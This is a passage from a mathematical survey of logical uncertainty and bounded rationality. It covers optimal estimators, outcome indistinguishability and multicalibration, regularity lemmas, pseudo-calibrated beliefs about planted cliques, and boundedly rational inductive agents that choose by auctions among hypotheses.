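The example with one digit per level shows how far this standard is from logical induction. On the list of digits at positions $2^k$, a logical inductor's prices approach 10% if its own prices don't help to predict the digits, because a trader who always bet on 0% would eventually lose money. Under this standard, a rival estimator's success at one level never offsets its errors at another. The same is true for the blocks of 10, 100 and 1,000 statements that all share one truth value, because a block spread over a level amounts to a single question.

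| | Logical inductor | Optimal estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A list, in order | A population for each $k$ |
| Judges | Traders, over the whole list | Rival estimators, for each $k$ separately |
| Source of answers | Theorems published so far | Advice, or practice questions it generates |
| Time | Much more than its traders have | Polynomial, like its rivals |

MIRI describes the estimators as putting more weight on efficiency and tractability. However, they require a distribution over questions, which Kosoy and Appel take as given in the problem statement.

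In Kosoy and Appel's own story, the distribution isn't obvious. The relevant population is the licence plates this friend would bet on, not all licence plates. If the friend bets only on numbers whose factors they know, all those numbers are composite, and the 24% estimate is badly wrong. Kosoy and Appel stipulate that the friend is no prodigy at mental arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. Without these assumptions, the prime number theorem wouldn't be enough to determine the estimate.

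An estimator that is optimal on one population, given enough advice, stays optimal when a fast program reweights the questions. If the program keeps only a tenth of the questions, the permitted error grows tenfold. Two people who disagree about how common odd numbers or long numbers are can therefore use the same estimator.

But this protection fails when the reweighting is hard to compute. For example, the best estimate is 100% for the population of hard-core puzzles whose answer is "yes", which anyone can produce by drawing strings until the answer is "yes". Yet a solver who receives one of these puzzles can't tell it from a puzzle drawn from the full population, where the best estimate is 50%. The solver has to know or assume how the question was picked, because no fast computation on the question itself will reveal it.

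Kosoy tried other ways of setting up the population. Kosoy's *optimal predictors for global probability measures* uses a single distribution over all questions, so each question keeps a fixed share of the population and only the estimator's time grows. A rival can have the answers to the thousand most likely questions written into it, so an optimal estimator must eventually do about as well on those. Kosoy's *bounded solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* treats sequence prediction as a population problem. A machine that tosses coins prints an endless string of bits, the question is a string that it might have printed so far, and the answer is the probability that the next bit is a 1. Kosoy hoped that a single estimator would be optimal for every such machine within a time limit, but called one step only "likely to be a theorem". Even if that step can be proved, the method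 needs a distribution over whole sequences, which the digits of π don't supply.

Kosoy and Appel also thought their theory closely related to Lutz's measure, which *Resource Bounded Measure* (2011) sets out, and left the formal comparison to future work. Nobody seems to have published one since. One half of it is easy. Suppose that the answers to all questions, in order of length, form a sequence that is random for $p$ to Lutz's gamblers, and let $D_m$ pick one of the $2^m$ questions of length $m$ at random. If a deterministic polynomial-time estimator beat the constant $p$ by $1/m^c$ at infinitely many lengths, a gambler could reserve some capital for each length and bet on all the questions there as the estimator suggests. This would multiply the reserve by at least

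$$e^{\,2^m/(16\,m^{2c})}$$

at each of those lengths, and the sequence wouldn't be random after all. So always saying $p$ is optimal, at least against deterministic rivals. The other half fails. Lutz's gamblers have time exponential in $m$, and may be able to compute answers that look like coin tosses to every program whose time is only polynomial in $m$.

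## When do predicted outcomes look like real ones?

Suppose we replace the right answers to a set of questions with tosses of biased coins, using a predictor's probability for each question as the coin's bias. If nobody with limited computing time can notice the change, there is a good case for calling those probabilities correct. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a definition. It was motivated by programs that give a cancer patient, say, a 30% chance of surviving five years. Each patient lives through those years only once, so there is no frequency to compare the probability with. The same difficulty arises with a single digit of π.

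Let $x$ be a question drawn from a fixed population, $y$ its real answer (1 or 0), and $\tilde y$ the toss of a coin that gives 1 with the predicted probability $p(x)$. A distinguisher $A$ is an algorithm that reads a question together with an answer and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, with error $\varepsilon$, if for every $A$ in the class

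$$\big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\big|\leq\varepsilon.$$

The left side is $A$'s advantage. The predictor only has to make $A$ output 1 about as often on simulated answers as on real ones, so neither output counts as a pass.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the questions, and the predictor gives each question in it a 70% chance of having the answer 1, but only half of them do. A distinguisher can output 1 only when the question is in the group and the answer is 1. It then outputs 1 for $0.1\times0.5=5\%$ of the real pairs and $0.1\times0.7=7\%$ of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.02.

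The advantage is small because the distinguisher reads only one pair, which usually comes from outside the group. Among a thousand pairs, about a hundred would come from the group. About 50 of those would have true answers if the answers are real and about 70 if they are simulated, so the distinguisher would rarely confuse the two. Keeping the advantage below $\varepsilon/m$ for distinguishers that read one pair is enough to keep it below $\varepsilon$ for those that read $m$ pairs. Dwork and colleagues prove this for distinguishers of a given size that can also query the predictor.

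The definition is closely related to betting. If $p^*(x)$ is the true probability that the answer is 1, the advantage equals

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x)-p(x))\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\big]\Big|,$$

which is the average profit or loss of a gambler who buys $A(x,1)-A(x,0)$ tickets at the price $p(x)$. Kosoy and Appel's gambling condition has the same form, but with a negligible error in place of a fixed $\varepsilon$.

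### What the distinguisher can see

Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits the survival program. With no access to the program, the board sees only a patient's file and an outcome, which is either real or simulated. With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient. With oracle access, it can run the program on other patients too. With code access, it can read the program itself.

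The lower two levels match two conditions that Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018 to protect minorities from unfair predictions. Both start from a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multiaccurate if, in every group, its average prediction is close to the actual frequency. It is multicalibrated if, in every group, about a fraction $v$ of the claims it gives probability $v$ are true. The definition exempts very small sets of claims. Ann, who gave 50% to every claim that a hundred-digit number is even, fails both conditions if one of the groups is the numbers that end in an even digit.

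Indistinguishability with no access amounts to multiaccuracy. In the example, the advantage of 0.02 is the group's share of the population, 0.1, times the predictor's error in the group, 0.2. Conversely, any distinguisher defines two groups of questions, those on which it outputs 1 if the answer is 1 and those on which it outputs 1 if the answer is 0. If the average prediction is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the frequency of 1s in both groups, the distinguisher's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$.

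Multiaccuracy allows some very bad predictions. If every true probability is 50%, a predictor that outputs 0% or 100% at random is about right on average in every large group, as long as the collection of groups isn't too rich. A distinguisher with sample access can detect this predictor by outputting 1 whenever the answer matches the prediction. Simulated answers always match and real ones match half the time, so the advantage is 0.5. Dwork and colleagues show that sample access corresponds to multicalibration, which rules out such predictors.

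### Repairing a predictor

A simple algorithm produces predictors that pass at all four levels. It starts by giving every question 50% and looks for a distinguisher with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If it finds one, it changes the predictions to

$$p(x)+\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\big(A(x,1)-A(x,0)\big),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $\Delta$ is how much more often $A$ outputs 1 on real answers than on simulated ones. The algorithm then looks for another distinguisher, and stops when none is left.

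If the algorithm found the group in the example, $\Delta$ would be −0.02, so the repair would lower the group's predictions from 70% to 69% and leave all others unchanged. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it would make 14 such repairs and stop just below 60%, where the advantage falls under 0.01, even though the right figure is 50%. With this $\varepsilon$, predictions for a group that makes up only 1% of the population can be off by any amount. So $\varepsilon$ has to be much smaller than the share of the smallest group one cares about.

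Each repair lowers the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)^2]$ by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. If the algorithm starts with every prediction at 50%, the initial error is at most 1/4, so it makes at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ repairs, or 3,333 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. This bound doesn't depend on how complicated the truth is.

The finished predictor has to run the distinguishers used to repair it. Dwork and colleagues measure the predictor's size by the number of gates in a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations that handles questions of one length. In the table, $s$ is the size of the distinguishers and $d$ is the length of a question in bits. For code access, the distinguishers may be polynomially larger than the predictor's description.

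| Access | What the distinguisher gets besides the question and answer | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample | The prediction for this question | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle | Predictions for $q$ questions of its choice | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code | The predictor's circuit | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

A small predictor may exist and still be hard to find. The repairs require a sample of questions with their right answers. According to *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022), the original analysis needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$ and to the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. For a million distinguishers and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is billions of examples. Hu and colleagues replace the logarithm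 with a finer measure of how varied the distinguishers are. Finding a successful distinguisher can also require searching the whole class. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) tests a finished predictor by training a single distinguisher on examples set aside for the test, but a pass is evidence only against faults that the training can find.

*Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for questions that arrive in sequence, and it needs no sample in advance. Its total error over $T$ forecasts grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate. The procedure also works for outcomes that are numbers or lists of numbers.

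### When every true probability is 0 or 1

The repair algorithm works just as well when $p^*$ takes only the values 0 and 1, as $p^*$ does for a computation. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the answers are certain to be 1 and the other half certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can tell which questions are which. Such an observer can do no better than predict 50% every time. If one-way functions exist, the hard-core puzzles described earlier are such a population.

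Another example is the earlier question of whether the digit of π at a random position between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ is a 7, again supposing that a tenth of them are. A distinguisher that can compute the digits outputs 1 whenever the answer it is given is right, which real answers always are. Simulated answers are "yes" with probability 0.1, so they are right with probability $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$, and the advantage is 0.18. Hu and colleagues show that if the class contains all possible distinguishers, the largest advantage equals the average of $|p-p^*|$, which is also 0.18 here. A predictor can pass against that class at a small $\varepsilon$ only if it nearly always gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

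If the class contains only fast distinguishers, and none of them can predict the digits, then 10% passes. The probability is correct in the sense that we could replace every digit in the range with a random one and no distinguisher in the class would detect the change. Dwork and colleagues contrast this use of coin tosses to imitate a deterministic function with pseudorandomness in cryptography, where a deterministic program imitates coin tosses.

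The standard would be stricter if the distinguisher compared probabilities rather than answers. Dwork and colleagues also consider this version, in which the distinguisher always gets the real answer and has to tell the true probability from the predicted one. For a deterministic function, one very simple distinguisher is enough to force $p$ to within $\varepsilon$ of $p^*$ on average. It outputs 0 with probability $|y-p|$, so it never outputs 0 when shown the true probabilities. This stricter standard therefore requires omniscience, as the Brier score does without a limit on computing.

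### Distinguishers that question the predictor

With oracle or code access, the predictor may have to be far larger than its distinguishers, and Dwork and colleagues give evidence that this is unavoidable. Their example uses cliques, which are sets of vertices in a network that are all joined to one another. The known methods for counting $k$-vertex cliques in a network of $n$ vertices take a number of steps that grows like $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$. But counts for different sizes are related, because a four-vertex clique consists of any one of its vertices and a triangle among that vertex's neighbours. If we add up the number of triangles among each vertex's neighbours, we therefore count every four-vertex clique four times.

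Now take a population of yes-or-no questions about the numbers of cliques of every size up to $k$. One distinguisher checks the answers about triangles by counting them. Another checks the answers about four-vertex cliques by asking the predictor about triangles, and so on up to $k$. Each needs only about $n^3$ steps and $n$ queries, because the predictor has already done the hard part. A predictor that is right about triangles but says 50% about four-vertex cliques will fail, since its own answers about triangles give the larger counts away. To pass them all with $\varepsilon=1/(100k)$, the predictor has to be right about nearly all the cliques of size $k$, and that takes almost as long as counting them. (A separate technique recovers exact counts from a predictor that is right about most networks, so errors don't build up from one size to the next.)

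The proof assumes that counting $k$-cliques takes about $n^{\alpha k}$ steps for some constant $\alpha>0$. Dwork and colleagues consider this plausible, but nobody has proved it. They also prove a version that assumes only that randomised polynomial-time programs can't solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory, but in that version $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as the questions get longer. Both results also apply to code access, because a distinguisher with the code can run it.

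The distinguishers need to choose their queries after receiving the question. If they can query the predictor only beforehand and keep a short summary of the results, they can do no more than distinguishers with sample access.

This example applies directly to logical uncertainty because all the answers in it are results of computations. The traders in a logical inductor's market can likewise use the price of one sentence to bet on another, and the market takes much more time to run than they do. If we want a predictor about as fast as its distinguishers, we may have to stop the distinguishers from using its answers to other questions.

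### Every function looks like a few coins

A version of the existence result for distinguishers with no access predates the definition. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved that for any function $g$ on $n$-bit strings, however hard to compute, some predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ fools every distinguisher of size $s$ to within error $\varepsilon$. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that this requirement on the predictor is the same as multiaccuracy.

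The theorem is known as a regularity lemma, after a result of Endre Szemerédi about networks. Szemerédi showed that any large, dense network can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) shows that when the questions are about which vertices of a network are linked, a strict form of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's lemma, and multiaccuracy corresponds to a weaker lemma by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan.

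Multicalibration, as Casacuberta and colleagues formulate it, divides any function's questions into about $1/\varepsilon$ pieces. A circuit not much larger than the distinguishers can tell which piece a question belongs to. Within each piece, apart from very small ones, the answers look to the distinguishers like tosses of a single coin. Suppose each question is whether a given hundred-digit number is prime, and the distinguishers check only whether the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Two pieces are then enough. One contains the numbers with at least one of these divisors, which are never prime, and the other contains the rest, of which about 1 in 61 is prime.

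These pieces resemble Garrabrant and colleagues' irreducible patterns. The Benford algorithm finds the right probability for a sentence if the sentence belongs to such a pattern, but it may not belong to one. For a finite population and a fixed $\varepsilon$, however, the pieces always exist and cover nearly every question.

Casacuberta and colleagues use them to strengthen the hardcore lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995. In the lemma's sharpest form, if every small circuit gets a function wrong on at least a fraction $\delta$ of questions, then there is a set containing a fraction $2\delta$ of the questions on which small circuits do hardly better than guessing. The new version doesn't assume that the function is hard. If the rarer answer makes up a fraction $b$ of a piece, then some set containing a fraction $2b$ of the piece has answers that look like tosses of a fair coin.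 In the piece made up of numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, one such set consists of all the primes and an equal number of composites chosen at random, which is about 3.3% of the piece.

*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) notes that the complexity of multicalibration is necessarily exponential in the number of possible answers to a question. A block of six decimal digits, for example, has a million possible answers. The paper proves a stronger regularity lemma whose complexity is only polynomial in the number of answers, and recommends trying multicalibration in a proof and then checking whether this lemma is enough.

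A small program that sees a few random examples of an unknown function can learn essentially nothing about it beyond its averages over easily recognisable pieces. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) study testers that see a function's values at a few random inputs. A tester for a property must usually accept functions that have the property and usually reject functions that differ substantially from every function that has it. They prove that if a small circuit can test a property this way, the property is close to one that depends only on the function's averages over such pieces.

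### Fooling larger distinguishers

In the 2009 theorem, the predictor is larger than the distinguishers it fools, so a slightly larger distinguisher might be able to tell its predicted outcomes from real ones. The same problem came up with $n^k$-random sequences, which a gambler with a little more time can predict perfectly. The problem seemed unavoidable here too, because for each size there are functions that no predictor of that size can imitate well enough to fool much larger distinguishers.

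However, those functions depend on the size. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) fix the function and then look for a suitable size. To see why one exists, we can start with a predictor of $s$ gates and allow distinguishers of up to $s^{100}$ gates. If a distinguisher succeeds, we use it to repair the predictor, which may now have somewhat more than $s^{100}$ gates. We then allow distinguishers up to the hundredth power of the new size. Every repair lowers the mean squared error, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ there can be at most 33 repairs. After the last repair, the predictor fools all distinguishers up to the hundredth power of its own size. If small circuits can compute the function, the process may end with a predictor that computes it.

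So for every function there is some computing budget at which a predictor stays correct even against distinguishers with a much larger budget. Dwork and Tankala note that this result was already implicit in the construction for code access. They also cite a 2024 result, based on a similar idea, that neural networks of a given size that minimise squared error are automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes.

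This also helps with the question of whether two correct predictors have to agree. If $p$ and $q$ both fool distinguishers large enough to run the two of them, a distinguisher can bet on the difference, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-q(x))^2\big]\leq 2\varepsilon.$$

A supersimulator's distinguishers are large enough for this argument, unlike those in the 2009 theorem, but the bound is weak. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows a typical difference of up to 45 percentage points, and the guaranteed size is as large as $n^{10^{300}}$, which is polynomial in $n$ but far too large for any computer. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the typical difference is at most 14 points, and the exponent is about $100^{10{,}000}$.

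### Beliefs about a hidden clique

Outcome indistinguishability tests one answer at a time, but a bounded reasoner may need consistent beliefs about many related facts. A standard example is the planted clique problem. In one version, a network has a million vertices, and a fair coin toss decides whether to join each pair. Then 200 vertices are picked at random and all joined to one another, forming the planted clique. The largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 vertices, so the finished network almost certainly determines which 200 vertices are in the planted clique. But the known polynomial-time methods for a network of $n$ vertices work only when the clique has at least around $\sqrt n$ vertices, which is 1,000 here.

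Before looking at the network, a bounded reasoner should give vertex 17 a probability of 200 in a million, or 0.02%, of being in the clique. Barak's blog post *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016) explains how to update this probability using something easy to compute, such as the vertex's number of neighbours. A vertex outside the clique has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500, and a member has about 100 more. If vertex 17 has 501,000 neighbours, Bayes' theorem raises its probability of being in the clique to about 0.029%.

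Doing this for every simple statistic and every combination of vertices soon becomes unmanageable. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, require all the estimates to match simple tests at once. Let $G$ be a network, let $w$ record which vertices are in the clique, and let $\tilde{\mathbb E}_G f$ be the reasoner's estimate of some quantity $f(G,w)$. The estimates are pseudo-calibrated if

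$$\mathbb{E}_{G\text{ random}}\big[\tilde{\mathbb E}_G f\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(G,w)\text{ planted}}\big[f(G,w)\big]$$

for every simple $f$, where "simple" means a polynomial of low degree in the links and the memberships. One such $f$ is the number of neighbours of vertex 17 if it is in the clique, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.02% for every vertex gets the average membership right but fails on this $f$, because it ignores the fact that members have more neighbours.

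On the left side of the equation, the network is purely random and has no planted clique. The reasoner can't distinguish it from a network with one, so it has beliefs about a clique that doesn't exist, much like Hacking's reasoner, who takes impossible worlds seriously. Barak compares this to asking how likely a unicorn is to have blue eyes.

Barak and colleagues used these beliefs to find the limits of the sum-of-squares method, a family of algorithms that search for estimates satisfying certain rules. For example, the estimates must add up correctly, the estimate of a square can't be negative, and two vertices that aren't linked can't both be in the clique. If no estimates satisfy the rules, this proves there is no clique of the given size. They show that in a random network, pseudo-calibrated estimates almost always satisfy the rules for cliques of up to nearly $\sqrt n$ vertices. The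 polynomial-time versions of the method therefore can't rule out cliques far larger than any that exist.

These beliefs have a kind of coherence that outcome indistinguishability doesn't require, but only for low-degree quantities. Barak likes the sum-of-squares method as a model of a bounded reasoner partly because it matches the best known algorithms for many problems, though not all. In random 3XOR, each equation specifies whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even. With enough equations, almost every such system is unsolvable, and Gaussian elimination shows this in about $n^3$ steps. Pseudo-calibration nevertheless gives estimates as if the system were solvable, so beliefs can pass every low-degree test and still be wrong about something a fast program can check.

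## Do such beliefs lead to good choices?

People usually want a probability to help them make a decision. Suppose one option pays a dollar if the binary digit of π at position $10^{100}$ is a 1, and another pays 60 cents for certain. Someone who can't compute the digit and assigns a 50% probability to a 1 should take the 60 cents. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't recommend this, because it requires the person to compute the digit, as Savage had observed.

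The natural fix is to use a logical inductor's prices as probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. This works for the bet on π, but it can fail when the probabilities concern the agent's own choice.

### Bets that nobody settles

Every day an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, using a logical inductor's market to predict what it will receive from each choice. Bets on what the agent would receive for taking the ten are called off if it takes the five. A trader with most of the market's wealth can therefore bet that taking the ten would bring nothing. The agent then takes the five, the bet is called off, and the trader loses no money and can do the same the next day. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the five forever. Oesterheld and colleagues credit this kind of objection to Garrabrant. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of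 Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) had already left open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", such as what would follow if the agent made a choice that its program never makes.

If the agent takes a random bill about 1% of the time, the trader's bets are sometimes settled and the agent learns to prefer the ten. But random choices cause a different error when the payoff depends on a prediction. Suppose the agent also receives 100 dollars times the market's probability that it will take the five. An agent that takes the five on 99% of days gets about 104 dollars a day, and one that takes the ten that often gets about 11. The market can't predict the random choices, so on those days its probability is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the ten brings five dollars more. The agent therefore learns to take the ten.

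In another example, the simplified adversarial offer, no deterministic agent can both know what each option is worth and take the better one. Option $a_0$ pays 50 cents. Option $a_1$ pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ on this problem, and nothing otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other is worth more. Oesterheld and colleagues call the example extreme and unrealistic, but argue that a game between players who reason about each other has the same features.

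### Promises and tests

Their theory therefore uses only the payoffs an agent actually receives. In round $t$ the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one, announces an estimate $e_t$ of its payoff, and receives $r_t$. Estimates and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, here in dollars.

The agent must not overestimate on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t\leq T}(e_t-r_t)\leq 0.$$

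An agent that always estimates 0 satisfies this whatever it chooses, so there is a second requirement. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option on each round and promises a payoff $h_t$. The agent rejects the hypothesis on round $t$ if $h_t>e_t$. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, there must be a set $M$ of rounds on which it tested the hypothesis by choosing the recommended option, and the hypothesis's record on those tests,

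$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\leq T}(r_t-h_t),$$

must fall to minus infinity as $T$ runs through the rounds of rejection. Such a fall takes infinitely many tests. So the agent must keep testing every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects, and it may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the broken promises add up without limit. An agent that meets both requirements for a class of hypotheses is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for that class. The usual class consists of the efficiently computable hypotheses.

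In the adversarial offer, one hypothesis always recommends $a_0$ and promises 50 cents. Because $a_0$ pays exactly that, the hypothesis's record is always 0, and a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the BRIA's estimate is therefore at least 50 cents, so its average payoff must be too. Since $a_1$ pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent must choose $a_0$ on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The dollar that $a_1$ would have paid creates no contradiction because it never enters the calculation.

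The promises are necessary because an agent that only compared how much hypotheses had earned could be misled by its own choice of tests. Suppose the options are 20 and 40 cents on some days, and 60 and 90 on others. If the agent tests "take the larger amount" only on the poor days and "take the smaller amount" only on the rich days, the first earns 40 cents a test and the second earns 60, so the worse rule looks better. With promises, the first hypothesis can promise 40 cents on poor days and 90 on rich ones. It earns what it promised every time it is tested, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

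### Choosing between a digit and a sure payoff

Now suppose that in round $t$ the agent chooses between a sure payoff $x_t$ and a bet that pays one dollar if the binary digit of π at position $2^t$ is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Suppose also that these digits look like fair coin tosses to anyone with the agent's computing power.

The hypothesis that always recommends the sure payoff and promises $x_t$ has a record of 0 on every test set. So $e_t\geq x_t$ from some round on.

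A second hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. If the agent kept rejecting it, it would have to be tested infinitely often. Half the digits in any set of tests the agent could pick out are 1s, so the average payoff in those tests would be $\varepsilon$ more than promised, and the hypothesis's record would rise without limit. The agent therefore has to stop rejecting it. So for every $\varepsilon>0$, the agent's estimate eventually stays above $\max(x_t,\tfrac12)-\varepsilon$. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average payoff must in the long run be at least the average of $\max(x_t,\tfrac12)$.

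But the agent can't pick digits that pay more than 50 cents on average. Taking the digit when $x_t>\tfrac12$ therefore costs it $x_t-\tfrac12$ on average, and refusing it when $x_t<\tfrac12$ costs $\tfrac12-x_t$. Averaged over all rounds, these losses must go to 0, so the agent learns to take the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the sure payoff when it is above. It can keep making mistakes only on a vanishing fraction of rounds or where $x_t$ is so close to one half that they cost almost nothing. If $x_t$ alternates between 30 and 60 cents, always taking the sure payoff earns an average of 45 cents a round and always taking the digit earns 50, while taking the digit at 30 and the sure payoff at 60 earns 55.

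### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty, and it bids the payoff it promises or its whole balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the payoff. In round $n$, the $i$th hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example $1/(n\,i^2)$ dollars.

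No account ever falls below zero, because no hypothesis bids more than it has. The total in the accounts equals all allowances so far, plus the agent's payoffs, minus its estimates. The estimates therefore can't exceed the payoffs by more than the total allowance, which is about 24 dollars after a million rounds, or less than a hundredth of a cent per round.

The auction also meets the testing requirement. A hypothesis can promise more than the winning bid only when its account can't cover the promise, so the account holds less than a dollar. But each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis must have spent that money on winning bids, and its total return must have fallen further and further short of what it promised.

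A good hypothesis may go untested for a long time. Suppose the sure payoff is always 30 cents, the first hypothesis on the list recommends it, and the tenth recommends the digit. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis takes about six trillion rounds to accumulate 30 cents. A larger allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ dollars also satisfies the conditions and shortens the wait to about 250 rounds, but it weakens the limit on overestimation to about a third of a cent per round after a million rounds.

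The agent has to use more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Suppose it covers every hypothesis computable in $O(g(t))$ steps, and infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below a dollar. If the agent itself ran in $O(g(t))$ steps, one of these hypotheses could simulate it on those rounds, recommend a different option, and promise a dollar. On all other rounds it would promise nothing. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often and never test it on a round where it promised anything, so the agent wouldn't be a BRIA. The auction needs only slightly more time, $O(g(t)\,q(t))$ steps, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes. A logical inductor spends much of its extra time finding prices at which its traders can't profit, whereas this agent only has to find the highest bid.

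### Payoffs that look random

The argument about π works for any payoffs that look random to the agent, even if their averages change from round to round. Let $y_1,y_2,\dots$ be payoffs and let $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ be their supposed means. Oesterheld and colleagues call the payoffs bounded von Mises–Wald–Church random if the average of $y_t-\mu_t$ tends to 0 over every infinite set of rounds that a selection rule can pick out in $O(h(t))$ steps from the information available at the time. This is Dawid's calibration test with $\mu_t$ as the forecast. (The published definition has a sum in place of the average, but the proof uses the average.) The available information includes anything the options reveal, such as a remark that the trillionth digit of π is a 2.

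Suppose that every round offers an option whose payoffs, on the rounds when the agent takes it, are random in this sense. If an efficiently computable hypothesis can identify the option and compute $\mu_t$, a BRIA that runs in $O(h(t))$ steps satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t\leq T}(r_t-\mu_t)\geq 0.$$

The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $\mu_t-\varepsilon$. For example, suppose odd rounds offer a dollar if some remote digit of π is a 7, and even rounds offer a dollar if such a digit is even. If the payoffs look random with means of 10 and 50 cents, the agent earns at least 30 cents a round on average.

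The payoffs must look random to tests that have as much time as the agent, which has more time than the hypotheses. An agent that could compute the digits of π might test the hypothesis that recommends them only when the digit was 0. The hypothesis would then have a terrible record, and the agent could keep rejecting it. A logical inductor raises the same problem, because its prices can reveal answers that no trader could compute alone.

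A second theorem uses betting strategies instead of selection rules. It covers payoffs of 0 or 1 that are random at fair-coin odds and guarantees an average of at least 50 cents. If the tests of a hypothesis that recommends this option kept paying clearly less on average, a gambler could get rich by betting on 0 at every test. Oesterheld and colleagues call this kind of randomness Schnorr bounded randomness, but their definition only requires the gambler's wealth to exceed every bound, which is Lutz's condition in the terms used earlier. The theorem adds little to the first one, because payoffs on which no gambler can get rich also pass the selection rules that such gamblers can imitate, and the betting version covers only a mean of one half.

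### When avoiding regret costs money

Researchers who study repeated choice usually want an agent to have low regret, which here means that other choices wouldn't have paid much more. A deterministic agent can't achieve low regret in the adversarial offer, because whenever it takes the 50 cents, the other option would have paid a dollar. An agent that randomises can, provided that whoever sets the payoffs can't predict its random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should depend on that assumption, and they give an example in which low regret is the wrong aim.

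Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about choices that somebody has predicted. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses option 1. That option pays $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$ dollars, and option 2 always pays $\tfrac p4$ more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 75 cents but could regret not taking option 2, which would have paid a dollar, while one that always takes option 2 gets 25 cents and has no regret. The expected regret is $p^2/4$, so minimising it leads to the lowest payoff. A deterministic BRIA learns to take option 1, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a payoff of 75 cents is correct whenever the agent takes that option.

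When the other party is also a BRIA, the criterion allows many outcomes. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two BRIAs can settle on cooperating almost always, or on cooperating in only about a tenth of the rounds and defecting in the rest. In general, they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents by having each one test tempting hypotheses only in rounds when the other punishes it, so a hypothesis that promises a large gain from defecting builds up a bad record.

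### Plans and time limits

A BRIA tries to maximise only the current round's payoff and ignores how its choice affects later decisions. It may therefore take a dollar today even if that rules out a hundred dollars tomorrow. The testing requirement also applies to options that could do permanent damage.

Extending the auction to plans isn't straightforward. Suppose a plan pays 15 dollars if a coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, so a hypothesis can reasonably bid 10 for the payoff. If a rival can buy the payoff for 11 after the toss, it will do so only after heads. The first hypothesis then gets 11 or 5 dollars, an average of 8, and can no longer afford to bid 10, so the agent may choose a worse plan. But if rivals can't take over a plan, a rich hypothesis can buy up long plans cheaply and keep better hypotheses out.

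The guarantees for BRIAs also hold only in the long run. Later work on a related approach gives bounds for finite time. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study models that assign each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, much like the interval forecasts discussed earlier. On each round the environment may pick any distribution in the set, and may take the agent's past behaviour into account. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best payoff that the true model guarantees,

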